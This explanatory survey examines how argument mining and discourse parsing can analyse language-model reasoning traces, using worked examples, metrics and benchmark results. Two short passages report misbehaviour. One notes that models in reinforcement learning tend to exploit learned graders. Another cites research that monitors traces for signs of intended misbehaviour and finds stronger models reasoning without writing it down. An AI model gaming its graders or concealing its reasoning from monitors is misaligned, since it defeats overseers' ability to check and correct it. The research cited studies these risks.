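# Argument Mining and Discourse Parsing for the Analysis of Machine Reasoning Traces

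## Reasoning traces and two ways of analysing text

Argument mining and discourse parsing are two branches of computational linguistics, which uses computer programs to study language. Argument mining finds the claims in a text, the premises offered for them, and the relations of support and attack between the two. Discourse parsing finds the relations, such as cause or contrast, that connect the parts of a text. Researchers developed both on human writing, mostly essays, news articles and legal or scientific documents. Since 2025 they have tried similar methods on the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before they answer a question.

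### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. Another common name for it is chain of thought. Here is a short invented one, with its steps numbered:

1. We need 17 × 24.
2. 17 × 20 = 340.
3. 17 × 4 = 78.
4. So the total is 418.
5. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68.
6. So the total is 408.
7. Let me check another way: 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168, which makes 408.
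8. The answer is 408.

Step 3 is wrong. The addition in step 4 is correct, but one of the numbers added is wrong. Step 5 corrects the error, and step 7 checks the work a different way, by splitting 17 instead of 24.

Real traces can be far longer. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,260 traces from five models using *ReasoningFlow*, a scheme that turns a trace into a graph of labelled steps and links. QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese developer Qwen, averaged 455.6 steps per problem on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. At the other end, an ordinary Qwen model averaged 29.2 steps on debate questions such as whether to prohibit flag burning.

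The difference comes largely from training. People first got traces out of ordinary language models by putting a few worked examples before the question or adding "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model writes a long trace without such prompting because its developers have trained it to do so before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes one way to do this. The researchers took an existing language model and applied reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model produced sixteen attempts at each question, and each attempt earned reward only for a correct final answer and for placing the reasoning between the required markers. The researchers did not use a second model to grade the reasoning because they had found that, in large-scale training, the model being trained tends to learn to exploit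 such graders.

The arithmetic of the reward explains a good deal about what the traces look like. Each attempt gets a score relative to its group,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$. Suppose that four of the sixteen attempts are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every right attempt scores +1.73 and every wrong one −0.58. (The reward for format cancels out if all sixteen attempts earn it.) That one number covers the whole attempt. A trace with a blunder, a correction and a right answer therefore gets the same credit as a trace with no blunder at all, and nothing in the score separates the steps that mattered from the ones that didn't.

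During this training, responses grew steadily longer, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Both length and accuracy jumped late in the run, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The researchers also saw a sudden rise in the use of the word "wait", which they called an "aha moment". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the resulting model's traces, reports that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark places where the model reconsiders earlier text.

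It is unclear how much of this was new. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the base model DeepSeek had started from on 500 mathematics questions and found "wait" and "aha" in its responses before any reinforcement learning. Such passages became more frequent with training, but they were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. In *SRPO* (2025), a separate training run, rechecking and backtracking were rare early on and gradually increased. Reinforcement learning probably amplifies a pattern already present in the base model's output, to a degree that varies with the base model.

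The conversational tone of many traces is also partly deliberate. DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model with reinforcement learning alone, and the model wrote text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the version meant for general use, the researchers added thousands of training examples of conversational, human-like thinking and a reward for keeping to one language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because it made the text easier to read.

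### Why the structure matters

A trace of 455 steps is tedious to read, and a list of steps does not show which ones the answer depends on. In the invented trace, the answer depends on steps 2, 5 and 6, and step 7 independently confirms it. Steps 3 and 4 do not contribute to it. A program that rejected every trace containing a wrong step would reject this one, although its answer is right.

That situation is normal. Among the reasoning models that Lee and colleagues examined, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no connection to a final answer. Language models both linked the steps and identified the errors, so the exact percentage may be inaccurate, but only a large error would change the conclusion.

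A simpler approach is to count telltale words. *SRPO* does this, treating "wait", "but" and "maybe" as signs of hesitation. Such a count can show that a model is reconsidering something, but not what it is reconsidering. *REASONINGFLOW* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the scheme, criticises methods that sort steps into categories for the same reason, since a label like "verification" doesn't identify which earlier statement the model is verifying. If the steps are linked, one can follow the links backwards from the answer to collect the steps it needs. *REASONINGFLOW* suggests using this to shorten long traces before training other models on them, and to judge a step using only the steps it depends on.

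*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring traces as a safety measure, to look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It warns that some misbehaviour would go undetected and that the opportunity to monitor traces might not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) provides evidence for the second concern, reporting that stronger base models were better at reasoning without writing it down. Analysing the text of a trace cannot recover the structure of this unwritten reasoning.

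### Two questions about the same text

Argument mining identifies what someone claims and on what grounds. Lawrence and Reed's survey *Argument Mining* (2019) contrasts it with opinion mining, which can establish what people think of a product or a policy but not why they think it. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) defines an argument as a set of propositions in which some, the premises, are meant to support or challenge another, the conclusion. *ArgBench* (2026) describes the traditional procedure as having four stages: cutting the text into units, labelling each unit, deciding which pairs of units are related, and naming the relation in each pair.

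Discourse parsing identifies how the parts of a text relate to one another. It applies to any coherent text, including a recipe or a story in which nobody argues for anything. In Rhetorical Structure Theory, one of the main frameworks, an analyst joins neighbouring stretches of text by relations such as reason or concession until a single tree covers the whole text.

Take two sentences:

> The bridge should stay closed. Inspectors found a crack in it last week.

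An argument miner would label the opening sentence a claim and the other a premise, with a support relation from premise to claim. A discourse parser would link the same two sentences and call the relation "reason". Here the analyses differ in little more than vocabulary. If "should stay closed" is changed to "is closed", the discourse parser would still record a relation, since the crack explains the closure. But on the natural reading, the argument miner would find no argument, because the writer is explaining a fact that readers already accept rather than arguing for it.

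Mismatches occur in the other direction too. Stede, Afantenos and colleagues (2016), in *Parallel Discourse Annotations on a Corpus of Short Texts*, compared argument and discourse analyses of 112 short argumentative texts, each about five segments long. The two kinds of analysis shared 60% of their links, ignoring labels. Peldszus and Stede (2016), in *Rhetorical structure and argumentation structure in monologue text*, examined why the rest differed. In 95 of the 112 texts, the central claim of the argument was also the most important segment in the discourse tree, so the broad outline usually matched. Of the 261 support links, 117 had no direct counterpart in the tree, but one can recover 70 of these by following the tree's grouping of segments into a list or something similar. In 21 cases the annotators saw different relations, with one person marking support where another saw only background.

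Attacks matched discourse links less often. Stede and colleagues found no matching link for 72% of rebuttals, where one segment denies another. In one of their texts, the writer claims that health insurers should cover alternative treatments, concedes that not all of them may have been proven in clinical trials, and replies that their benefit alongside conventional medicine has been demonstrated. In the argument analysis, the concession attacks the claim and the reply counters that attack. In the discourse tree, the concession attaches to the reply, and the reply becomes a reason for the claim, so no link directly represents the conflict between the concession and the claim. This omission would be serious for reasoning traces, which routinely correct earlier statements. In the invented trace, an analysis that left out the conflict between step 5 and step 3 would miss the point of step 5.

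These methods are an obvious thing to try on traces, because a trace, like an argumentative essay, is a sequence of steps towards a conclusion. But in the 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues gave two reasons why the existing schemes do not fit traces without changes. First, polished prose rarely contains verification, because writers check their work before publication and leave the checking out of the text. Second, a writer who has planned a text can put the claim before its grounds, as in the bridge example, whereas a language model produces a trace from left to right. On their account, each step in a trace therefore depends only on what came earlier, much as in improvised speech.

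### Two tests of transfer

Researchers can test whether a scheme made for human text carries over to traces by measuring how consistently people apply it to them and how accurately a program reproduces their annotation. Consistency among people comes first, because where careful readers disagree about the right analysis, a program has no single answer to reproduce.

The usual measure of consistency is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement between annotators for chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

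$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement to expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Suppose two people label each of the eight steps in the invented trace as "calculation" or "other" and differ only on step 5, so $D_o$ = 1/8 = 0.125. Suppose also that eleven of their sixteen labels are "calculation" and five are "other". Two labels drawn at random from the sixteen would differ with probability 2 × 11 × 5 / (16 × 15) = 0.458, which is $D_e$. Alpha is 1 − 0.125/0.458, or about 0.73, which is lower than the raw agreement of 87.5%.

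The correction for chance lowers alpha most when one label dominates. If each annotator marks one step as "other", and they pick different steps, they still agree on six steps out of eight. But with fourteen "calculation" labels and only two "other" labels between them, $D_e$ falls to 0.233 while $D_o$ is 0.25, so alpha is −0.07, slightly worse than chance. This matters particularly for links, because most pairs of steps in a long trace have no link, so two annotators could agree on nearly every pair without agreeing on a single link.

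Programs are usually scored by F1, which Lawrence and Reed define as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the program's proposals that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct items that the program finds). If a human annotator draws ten links in a trace and a program proposes eight, six of them matching, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.6. F1 is then 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) = 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so it is hard to get a high F1 by maximising only one of them. If the trace has eight steps, there are 28 possible pairs, and a program that linked every pair would find all ten links, giving a recall of 1, but its precision would be 10/28 = 0.36 and its F1 only 0.53.

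Lee and colleagues ran both tests on their own scheme. Four of them annotated 31 traces, with two people on each trace, and reached an alpha of 0.885 for the step labels and 0.919 for the links. By the usual standard, an alpha above 0.8 is highly reliable. However, these annotators already knew the scheme well, and one of them had divided the traces into steps beforehand. The result shows that well-prepared people can apply the scheme consistently, but outsiders starting from raw text might do worse.

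Language models did well at labelling the steps but much less well at linking them. The best of five models, working from the same ready-made steps, scored an F1 of 0.865 for labels and 0.646 for links, where a correct link also had to have the right type. The link score is not directly comparable with the human alpha of 0.919, because alpha gives credit for agreeing that a pair has no link and F1 does not. Measured by alpha, the best agreement between a model and a human was 0.820 for labels, within 0.07 of human consistency, and 0.677 for links, 0.24 below it.

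## How argument mining extracts claims and premises from human writing

An argument-mining program turns a text into a diagram of statements joined by arrows that mean "supports" or "attacks". It usually works through the four stages in order, from finding the units to naming the links. Mistakes in one stage carry into later ones, since a program cannot link a premise it failed to find.

The most widely used test material is a set of 402 student essays. Stab and Gurevych (2017), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, took them from essayforum.com, where students post drafts for feedback, and had annotators mark the arguments by hand. Many newer programs use the same essays, so methods nearly ten years apart can be compared.

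### The persuasive-essay scheme

The scheme has three labels. The major claim is the author's standpoint on the topic and usually appears in the introduction and again in the conclusion. A claim is the central statement of one argument for or against that standpoint. A premise is a reason for or against a claim or another premise. The scheme has no label for the warrant, Stephen Toulmin's term for the general rule that connects a reason to a claim.

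Here is an invented essay of four sentences:

> In my opinion, the town library should open on Sundays. Sunday opening would help people who work all week, because they can rarely visit on other days. Admittedly, it would strain the library's budget. However, volunteers have offered to run the desk, so the extra cost would be small.

An annotator would leave "In my opinion", "because", "Admittedly", "However" and "so" outside the units, although these words are good clues to the labels. Six units remain, and they form this tree:

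```
MAJOR CLAIM: the town library should open on Sundays
├─ for: CLAIM 1, Sunday opening would help people who work all week
│   └─ supports: PREMISE 1, they can rarely visit on other days
└─ against: CLAIM 2, it would strain the library's budget
    └─ attacks: PREMISE 3, the extra cost would be small
        └─ supports: PREMISE 2, volunteers have offered to run the desk
```

The word before each unit gives its relation to the unit above it. Premise 3 attacks an objection, so it indirectly defends the major claim.

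It is a tree because each premise has exactly one target. Stab and Gurevych chose this restriction because theorists often treat a premise that supports two claims as two separate arguments, and because essay writers tend to collect reasons under one claim at a time. They admitted that there was little evidence either way, since the only study they knew of had found shared premises in 5.26% of the arguments in political speeches. Calculations easily break the rule, as in the invented trace about 17 × 24, where the step "17 × 20 = 340" is used to reach both the wrong total and the corrected one.

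The finished corpus contains 751 major claims, 1,506 claims and 3,832 premises. About a third of the text lies outside any unit. Between the premises and their targets there are 3,613 support links and only 219 attacks, so the essays are a poor place to learn what disagreement looks like. (The 112 short texts that Stede and colleagues compared are unusual in the other direction. 97 of them contain an attack, because the writing instructions encouraged an objection.)

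Three annotators independently marked 80 of the essays, following 31 pages of guidelines. Stab and Gurevych measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. Kappa was 0.88 for major claims, 0.83 for premises, 0.64 for claims, 0.71 for support links and 0.74 for attack links. Agreement was lowest for claims because they look like premises. When one annotator found a claim in a sentence, another annotator found a premise there 31% of the time. In the library essay, "the extra cost would be small" could easily pass for a claim because it has a reason of its own, and only its place in the whole tree makes it a premise.

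### What counts as an argument in other genres

The essay scheme assumes one author defending one standpoint, and many texts don't work like that.

Abstracts of clinical trials are a popular second test. *Argument Component Segmentation with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Caputo, Greco and La Cava, 2026) uses 659 of them, in which the premises are the trial's evidence. The annotators also labeled weaker opposition as a "partial attack". For full scientific articles, Stab and Gurevych describe a German corpus with four relations: support, attack, detail and sequence. The last two look more like discourse relations than argument relations, and agreement was only 0.43.

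The transcripts of US presidential debates used in *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues, 2026) contain about 29,000 claims and 26,000 premises. That is about 0.9 premises per claim, compared with 1.7 in the essays (counting major claims as claims). The candidates also interrupted each other, which makes it harder to tell where a unit begins and ends.

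Researchers who study court judgments often want to know what type of argument a court is using. Held and Habernal (2025), in *Contemporary LLMs struggle with extracting formal legal arguments*, tested language models on fine-grained argument types and found that the models struggled to extract them. AraucariaDB, an older collection of mixed texts, also records the type of reasoning, using Douglas Walton's catalogue of argument schemes.

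Some datasets leave out the structure of the text. The UKP corpus contains more than 25,000 sentences about topics such as nuclear energy and school uniforms. In this corpus, an argument is a single sentence that supports or opposes a position on the topic. The position is fixed in advance, so annotators don't have to link each argument to a claim in the text.

These differences make it risky to compare scores across datasets, even when two papers give the task the same name. They also make datasets harder to combine. For *AMELIA*, Savigny and Yun (2025) had to convert 19 datasets to a common format before training one model on them.

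### From optimised trees to language models

Stab and Gurevych's program used a separate model for each decision. The first marked each word as the beginning of a unit, inside a unit, or outside any unit. The second labelled the units, and the third classified every ordered pair of units in a paragraph as linked or not linked. Because the models worked independently, their outputs could conflict. The link model left 37.1% of premises without a link.

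To repair this, the program chose the set of links with the highest total weight,

$$\max_x \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,x_{ij},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if unit $i$ links to unit $j$ and 0 otherwise. Each unit could have at most one outgoing link, and the links could not form a loop. The weights combined the evidence from both models:

$$w_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}r_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{4}(s_j - s_i) + \tfrac{1}{4}c_j.$$

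Here $r_{ij}$ is 1 if the link model proposed the link, and $c_j$ is 1 if the label model called the target a claim. The score $s_i$ measures how much unit $i$ resembles a claim, judging by the proposed links:

$$s_i = \frac{\text{in}_i - \text{out}_i + n - 1}{L + n - 1},$$

where $\text{in}_i$ and $\text{out}_i$ count the proposed links into and out of the unit, $n$ is the number of units in the paragraph, and $L$ is the number of proposed links.

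Suppose the last two sentences of the library essay form a paragraph, and the link model proposes only the link from premise 3 (small cost) to claim 2 (strained budget). The scores are then 1 for claim 2, 2/3 for premise 2 (volunteers) and 1/3 for premise 3. The proposed link has a weight of 0.92, so the program keeps it. The program must also link premise 2 to something. A link to claim 2 has a weight of 0.33, while the correct link, to premise 3, has a weight of −0.08, so the program wrongly links premise 2 to claim 2.

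It made this mistake on real essays too. Of the 98 arguments in the test essays where one premise supports another, it got only 34.7% right. Stab and Gurevych attributed these errors to the weights, which favour links to claims.

The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The human figures come from scoring the annotators against one another. In every row after the first, the program started from units that people had marked.

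| Stage | Program of 2017 | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Finding units | 0.867 | 0.886 |
| Labelling units | 0.826 | 0.868 |
| Detecting links | 0.751 | 0.854 |
| Support or attack | 0.680 | 0.844 |

The program nearly matched people at finding units, then fell further behind at each later stage. Its labelling score is also less impressive given that a simple rule based on position, which for instance calls the first unit of each body paragraph a claim, scored 0.759. The rule works because 62% of the body paragraphs start with a claim. So part of what the program learned was how students lay out essays, which doesn't help with texts that are laid out differently.

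Afantenos, Peldszus and Stede explain in *Comparing decoding mechanisms for parsing argumentative structures* that a common approach at the time was to make local predictions and then search for the best overall structure. Researchers later replaced the hand-designed clues with neural networks already trained on large amounts of text, and then with large language models. Some fine-tune these models by training them further on annotated examples, while others only write a prompt that describes the task. Savigny and Yun fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on eight argument-mining tasks at once, and it did about as well as models trained on one task each.

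### Finding and labelling units today

Recent scores for finding argument units in the student essays range from 0.33 to 0.89. Most of this gap comes from how the researchers prepared their models and what they counted as a correct answer.

The low figure is from *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, which describes a pipeline of prompts for OpenAI's GPT models, with no training on the essays. A unit counted as correct only if it matched the human one exactly, so one extra word made it wrong. On this measure the pipeline scored an F1 of 0.33 on essays and 0.60 on medical abstracts. When the researchers accepted any unit that was at least 60% similar to the human one, the essay score rose to about 0.82. The models were mostly finding the right passages but placing the boundaries slightly differently.

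Elguendouze and colleagues obtained the high figure by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to copy out each essay with tags around the claims and premises. The model reached a macro F1 of 0.893 for finding and labelling them together. Prompting the same model without fine-tuning gave less than 0.23. They scored the text word by word, which is more lenient than exact matching because a misplaced boundary makes only a few words count as wrong.

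Their scoring also had a loophole, because it left out words that no longer lined up when the model miscopied the essay. After the researchers realigned the texts, the score was 0.845, which is still very good but weakens their remark that the model slightly exceeded the human score of 0.886. The human score was not a fair comparison anyway, since it covers boundaries without labels.

Caputo and colleagues also found that small fine-tuned models divide essays and medical abstracts into units about as well as human experts. A labelling model then labelled these units about as well as it labelled human-marked ones. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* names unit detection as the main bottleneck, which seems right for a system that relies on prompts. Unit detection is much less of a problem with enough annotated text of the right kind.

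Informal writing remains difficult even for fine-tuned models. Elguendouze and colleagues' highest score with a fine-tuned model was 0.76 on the presidential debates but only 0.56 on web discussions, and a different model did best on each. *ArgBench* uses a stricter test on web discussions that requires exact matches. The best fine-tuned model scored 0.270 on it, and GPT-4.1, which had no special training, scored 0.212.

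*ArgBench* is the broadest comparison of language models on this kind of work, with 46 tasks from 33 datasets. Sixteen are argument mining tasks, and the rest include judging the quality of arguments and writing new ones. GPT-4.1 was the best of eleven models at mining, averaging 0.536 when the prompt only described the task and 0.597 when it also contained four worked examples. Asking the model to think step by step gave 0.542, hardly better than the description alone. The average combines all four stages, so it doesn't show where the model went wrong. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the strongest current models may well do better.

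Labelling can be hard for a prompted model. Given human-marked units, the GPT pipeline labelled the essays with a macro F1 of 0.54, far below the 0.83 of the 2017 program. The pipeline has no separate labelling step for these datasets. It builds a graph and labels the top unit the major claim, the units directly below it claims, and the rest premises, so a wrong link produces a wrong label.

Many of the strongest published results skip the step of finding argument units in the text. Elguendouze and colleagues write that Cabessa, Hernault and Mushtaq reported state-of-the-art results in 2025 for labelling units and identifying relations with fine-tuned language models, but started from units that people had marked.

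### Why links are harder than labels

With human-marked units, the GPT pipeline scored an F1 of 0.515 for links in medical abstracts, and 0.462 when the type of link also had to be right. The paper compares these scores with 0.397 and 0.387 for an earlier system, which had to find its own units, so the improvement is probably smaller than it appears. In the longer essays, the link score was 0.229 with human-marked units and 0.004 without them. A link counts only if both ends are exactly right, so small boundary errors reduce the score to almost zero.

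Finding the links between units is hard partly because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of units. A paragraph with five units needs five labels but has 20 ordered pairs that might be linked, and one with ten units has 90. Most pairs have no link. Stab and Gurevych's annotators marked support in 18.4% of pairs and attack in 0.9%. A program that wrongly links even a small share of the unlinked pairs will therefore propose many false links.

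There are also fewer clues about which statement a premise supports. The word "because" is good evidence that a premise follows, but what that premise supports depends on what the statements mean, and often on something the writer left unsaid.

People also struggle to identify how argument units are linked. When one annotator marked a support link between two units, another saw no link 39% of the time and an attack only 0.6% of the time. Annotators rarely disagreed about whether a reason was for or against something, but they often disagreed about what it was a reason for, especially in paragraphs with several claims or with premises that support other premises.

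People may find it easier to identify links in reasoning traces than in essays. Lee and colleagues' annotators agreed on the links in traces with an alpha of 0.919, compared with a kappa of about 0.7 for the essays. The annotators' preparation and the set of possible links differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. A plausible reason is that a line of calculation often repeats the number it depends on, while a premise in an essay seldom repeats the claim it supports.

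In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) tried to improve link detection through debate between language models. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 models to classify 2,407 pairs of human-marked units from the test essays as support, attack or no relation. In a debate, one model argued for the most likely answer, another argued for the runner-up, and a third judged. Debating every pair gave a macro F1 of 0.561, lower than the 0.578 from the strongest single model without debate. Debating only the 14% of pairs where the initial answer was uncertain gave 0.585.

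That small lead may not be reliable. Baba and Chudziak chose the cut-off for uncertainty by comparing results on the same 2,407 pairs, and only 42 of those pairs were attacks, so a few different answers could change the ranking. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, which scored 0.522. But when they weighted each category by how common it was, RoBERTa scored higher, 0.721 to 0.672. It was better at recognising unrelated pairs but very poor at spotting attacks.

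Choosing between support and attack is much easier when the program is given the target. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) asked language models how an argument related to a given thesis. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, was right 91.9% of the time on Args.me, a collection from debate websites where every argument is either for or against. Its accuracy fell to 78.0% on the UKP corpus, where a sentence may also be no argument at all. The two collections differ in other ways, but the drop fits the pattern among the human annotators, who had more trouble telling whether there was a relation than which one it was. The models also shared some weaknesses, such as missing implied criticism. Rewording the prompt could change their answers, and combining answers from several wordings usually raised accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage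 points.

Fine-tuning helps less with identifying links between arguments when the text is unfamiliar. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) tested several models on 481 pairs of arguments from parliamentary debates. Larger reasoning models with no fine-tuning or worked examples did better than small fine-tuned models, including a Llama model that Savigny and Yun had fine-tuned on eight existing datasets of argument relations.

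## How discourse parsing represents the links between sentences

An argument-mining program can ignore any text that isn't part of an argument, but many discourse parsers have to represent the whole text, including background, asides and the order of events. Researchers disagree about what structure a parser should produce, so the main frameworks represent the same sentences in quite different ways.

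Here is an invented passage, divided into four units:

1. The bakery closed in March.
2. Its rent had doubled.
3. But then a neighbour offered the owner a garage,
4. so the bakery reopened in June.

### One tree for the whole text

In 1988, William Mann and Sandra Thompson proposed Rhetorical Structure Theory, which joins a whole text into a single tree. Most relations have a nucleus, which is the more important part, and a satellite, which a reader could more easily do without. A few, such as list and sequence, join parts of equal weight. An analyst chooses a relation by asking what effect the writer wanted to have on the reader. The bakery passage could give this tree:

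```
SEQUENCE (two parts of equal weight)
├─ nucleus: 1, The bakery closed in March.
│   └─ satellite (cause): 2, Its rent had doubled.
└─ nucleus: 4, so the bakery reopened in June.
    └─ satellite (cause): 3, But then a neighbour offered the owner a garage,
```

Removing the satellites leaves only that the bakery closed in March and reopened in June, which is a fair summary. *eRST* (Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for extending the theory, reports that this property attracted early researchers on automatic summarisation.

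The tree must be projective, meaning that links drawn as arcs above the text never cross. In the invented trace about 17 × 24, step 4 uses step 2 and step 5 corrects step 3, so these two links cross.

Lynn Carlson, Daniel Marcu and Mary Ellen Okurowski built the first large collection of such trees in 2001, from 385 *Wall Street Journal* articles. They used 78 relation labels, which parser developers often merge into 16.

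The bakery tree records only one of the two relations that "but then" marks. It shows that the offer came after the closure, but not that the offer reversed the bakery's fortunes. Johanna Moore and Martha Pollack had raised this kind of objection by 1992. The tree also doesn't distinguish relations marked by a word, such as "so", from those the analyst inferred.

### Separate relations, graphs and questions

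The Penn Discourse Treebank, which Rashmi Prasad and colleagues described in 2008, starts from the connectives, words such as "because" and "but". Annotators treat each connective as a relation between two pieces of text. Where neighbouring sentences have no connective, they insert one that fits and record the relation as implicit. The bakery passage yields four relations:

| Connective | In the text? | Relation | Units |
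|---|---|---|---|
| because | no, inferred | reason | 1 and 2 |
| but | yes | concession | 1 and 3 |
| then | yes | order in time | 1 and 3 |
| so | yes | result | 3 and 4 |

The annotation now includes both meanings of "but then". However, the four relations don't combine into a larger structure, so they don't show which part of the passage matters most or how one paragraph relates to the next. Zeldes and colleagues call this a major shortcoming but point out that it also makes annotation easier. Researchers have since built large collections of the same kind in several other languages, including Chinese and Turkish.

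Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides set out Segmented Discourse Representation Theory in 2003. It represents the whole text as a graph instead of a tree. In the bakery passage, one link would run from unit 1 to unit 2 (explanation), two from unit 1 to unit 3 (narration and contrast), and one from unit 3 to unit 4 (result). Links may cross, and a unit may have several. The theory defines its relations in formal logic and has no nuclei or satellites.

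Graphs suit conversation, where someone may answer a question after three other people have spoken. Much of the annotated material comes from players chatting during games. Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues (2026), in *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs*, list the relations in two collections of this material, including correction. In their example, from two people building something in Minecraft, one says "and 1 space to the right" and then "I meant to say 1 space to the left". Step 5 of the invented trace corrects step 3 in much the same way.

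Question-based models do without relation labels. They treat each sentence as the answer to a question, usually one that the writer left unstated. Fu (2025), in *A Survey of QUD Models for Discourse Processing*, describes three versions (QUD stands for "question under discussion"). In one version, the questions form a tree:

```
What happened to the bakery?
├─ It closed in March. (1)
│   └─ Why did it close? Its rent had doubled. (2)
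└─ What happened next? A neighbour offered the owner a garage. (3)
    └─ What did the offer lead to? The bakery reopened in June. (4)
```

Without further rules, an annotator could invent almost any question. The linguist Arndt Riester therefore requires that an unstated question refer only to things the text has already mentioned. "Why did the bakery reopen?" is not allowed for unit 3, because the text mentions the reopening only later.

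In another version, annotators read a text a little at a time, write down the questions it raises, and later judge how far the text has answered them. Wei-Jen Ko and colleagues developed a third version, in which every sentence after the first answers a question raised by an earlier sentence. Every link therefore points backward, as Lee and colleagues say the links in a reasoning trace do.

Fu argues that untrained people may find it easier to write questions than to choose among abstract labels. But two people can word the same question differently, which makes it hard to measure agreement or score a program. Two trained annotators who used Riester's method on parts of an interview had an average kappa of 0.52, which indicates moderate agreement.

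### Adding links to the tree

Zeldes and colleagues' enhanced version of Rhetorical Structure Theory keeps the tree and adds a second layer of links. For the bakery passage, the tree would still record a sequence, and an annotator would add a concession link anchored to the word "but". These secondary links may cross other links or connect parts that the tree already joins.

An annotator may add a secondary link only if a clear signal supports it. The signal is either a connective that matches no relation in the tree or an unmistakable grammatical construction, such as reported speech. Zeldes and colleagues added this rule because people already find it hard to agree on discourse relations.

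They applied the scheme to GUM, a collection of 213 English texts in twelve genres. Only 1,008 of its 29,950 relations, or 3.4%, were secondary links. The share was the same in a sample of the *Wall Street Journal* articles, but across GUM's genres it ranged from 2.0% in how-to guides to 6.6% in video blogs. It also varied by relation, reaching 14% for results and 10% for concessions.

A tree therefore captures most of the relations that annotators mark in human text, but it misses a disproportionate share of those that matter in an argument. The 3.4% figure is probably too low, because the scheme excludes extra relations without a clear signal.

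Annotators still had trouble with the secondary links. In a first trial on 24 texts, they agreed on the position, direction and label of only 22% of the links. After Zeldes and colleagues wrote more explicit guidelines, agreement was 41% on another twelve texts. For comparison, they cite a human score of 57% for the relations in ordinary trees.

### Building the structure automatically

A parser first divides the text into units. It can then build a tree from the bottom up or from the top down.

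A typical bottom-up parser reads the units in order. At each step it either takes in the next unit or joins the last two pieces it holds. For the bakery passage, it would take in units 1 and 2 and join them, do the same with units 3 and 4, and then join the two pairs. A top-down parser starts with the whole passage, splits it between units 2 and 3, and then splits each half. Both kinds of parser must also choose a relation for each join and decide which side is the nucleus.

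The usual score for a tree is the share of the parser's joins that also occur in the human tree. A tree over four units has three joins, and a single mistake can make more than one of them wrong. For instance, if the parser attaches unit 3 to the first two units, it can no longer join unit 3 to unit 4.

Zeldes and colleagues tested two existing parsers on GUM, using units that people had marked. The top-down parser scored 0.620 for the joins alone and 0.482 when the nucleus and the relation also had to be right. The bottom-up parser scored 0.595 and 0.457. The top-down parser's score for joins with the right relation was 0.492, not far below the human score of 0.571. The human score comes from a different study, so it is only a rough guide.

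The secondary links were much harder to find. The researchers' program scored 0.174 for complete secondary links when it started from a human-made tree, but only 0.030 when it started from the top-down parser's tree. If the tree is wrong, the program can't identify which relations are missing from it.

A language model can also write out the structure as text. Tomisaki and colleagues used one such parser, Llamipa, by Kate Thompson and colleagues, which processes a conversation one clause at a time. The model receives the new clause, up to fifteen earlier clauses and the relations between them. It then writes which earlier clauses the new one relates to and how, and these relations become part of the input for the next clause. The fifteen-clause limit works for the game dialogues because their links rarely reach further back, but it could miss links to early results in a trace of several hundred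 steps.

Mistakes seem to accumulate only slightly in such a procedure, even though each decision builds on earlier ones. On the Minecraft dialogues, Tomisaki and colleagues' parser had an average F1 of 0.79 when it worked from its own earlier output and 0.81 when it worked from the human annotation.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison of trained systems, a competition covering 39 datasets, 16 languages and six frameworks. Each team could use only one model per task, with at most 4 billion parameters. To make the frameworks comparable, the organisers merged more than 300 relation labels into 17.

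The best system for dividing text into units had a mean F1 of 0.916 when the organisers supplied sentence boundaries and grammatical information, and the best score without them was 0.874. For finding connectives, the best scores were 0.815 with this information and 0.799 without it. The best system for naming relations was right 71.2% of the time. The best figure in 2023 was 62.4%, but systems then chose from a much larger set of labels.

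Each system in the competition was given the two pieces of text and had to identify only the relation between them. A score of 71.2% therefore doesn't measure how well the system could have found the pairs without being given them.

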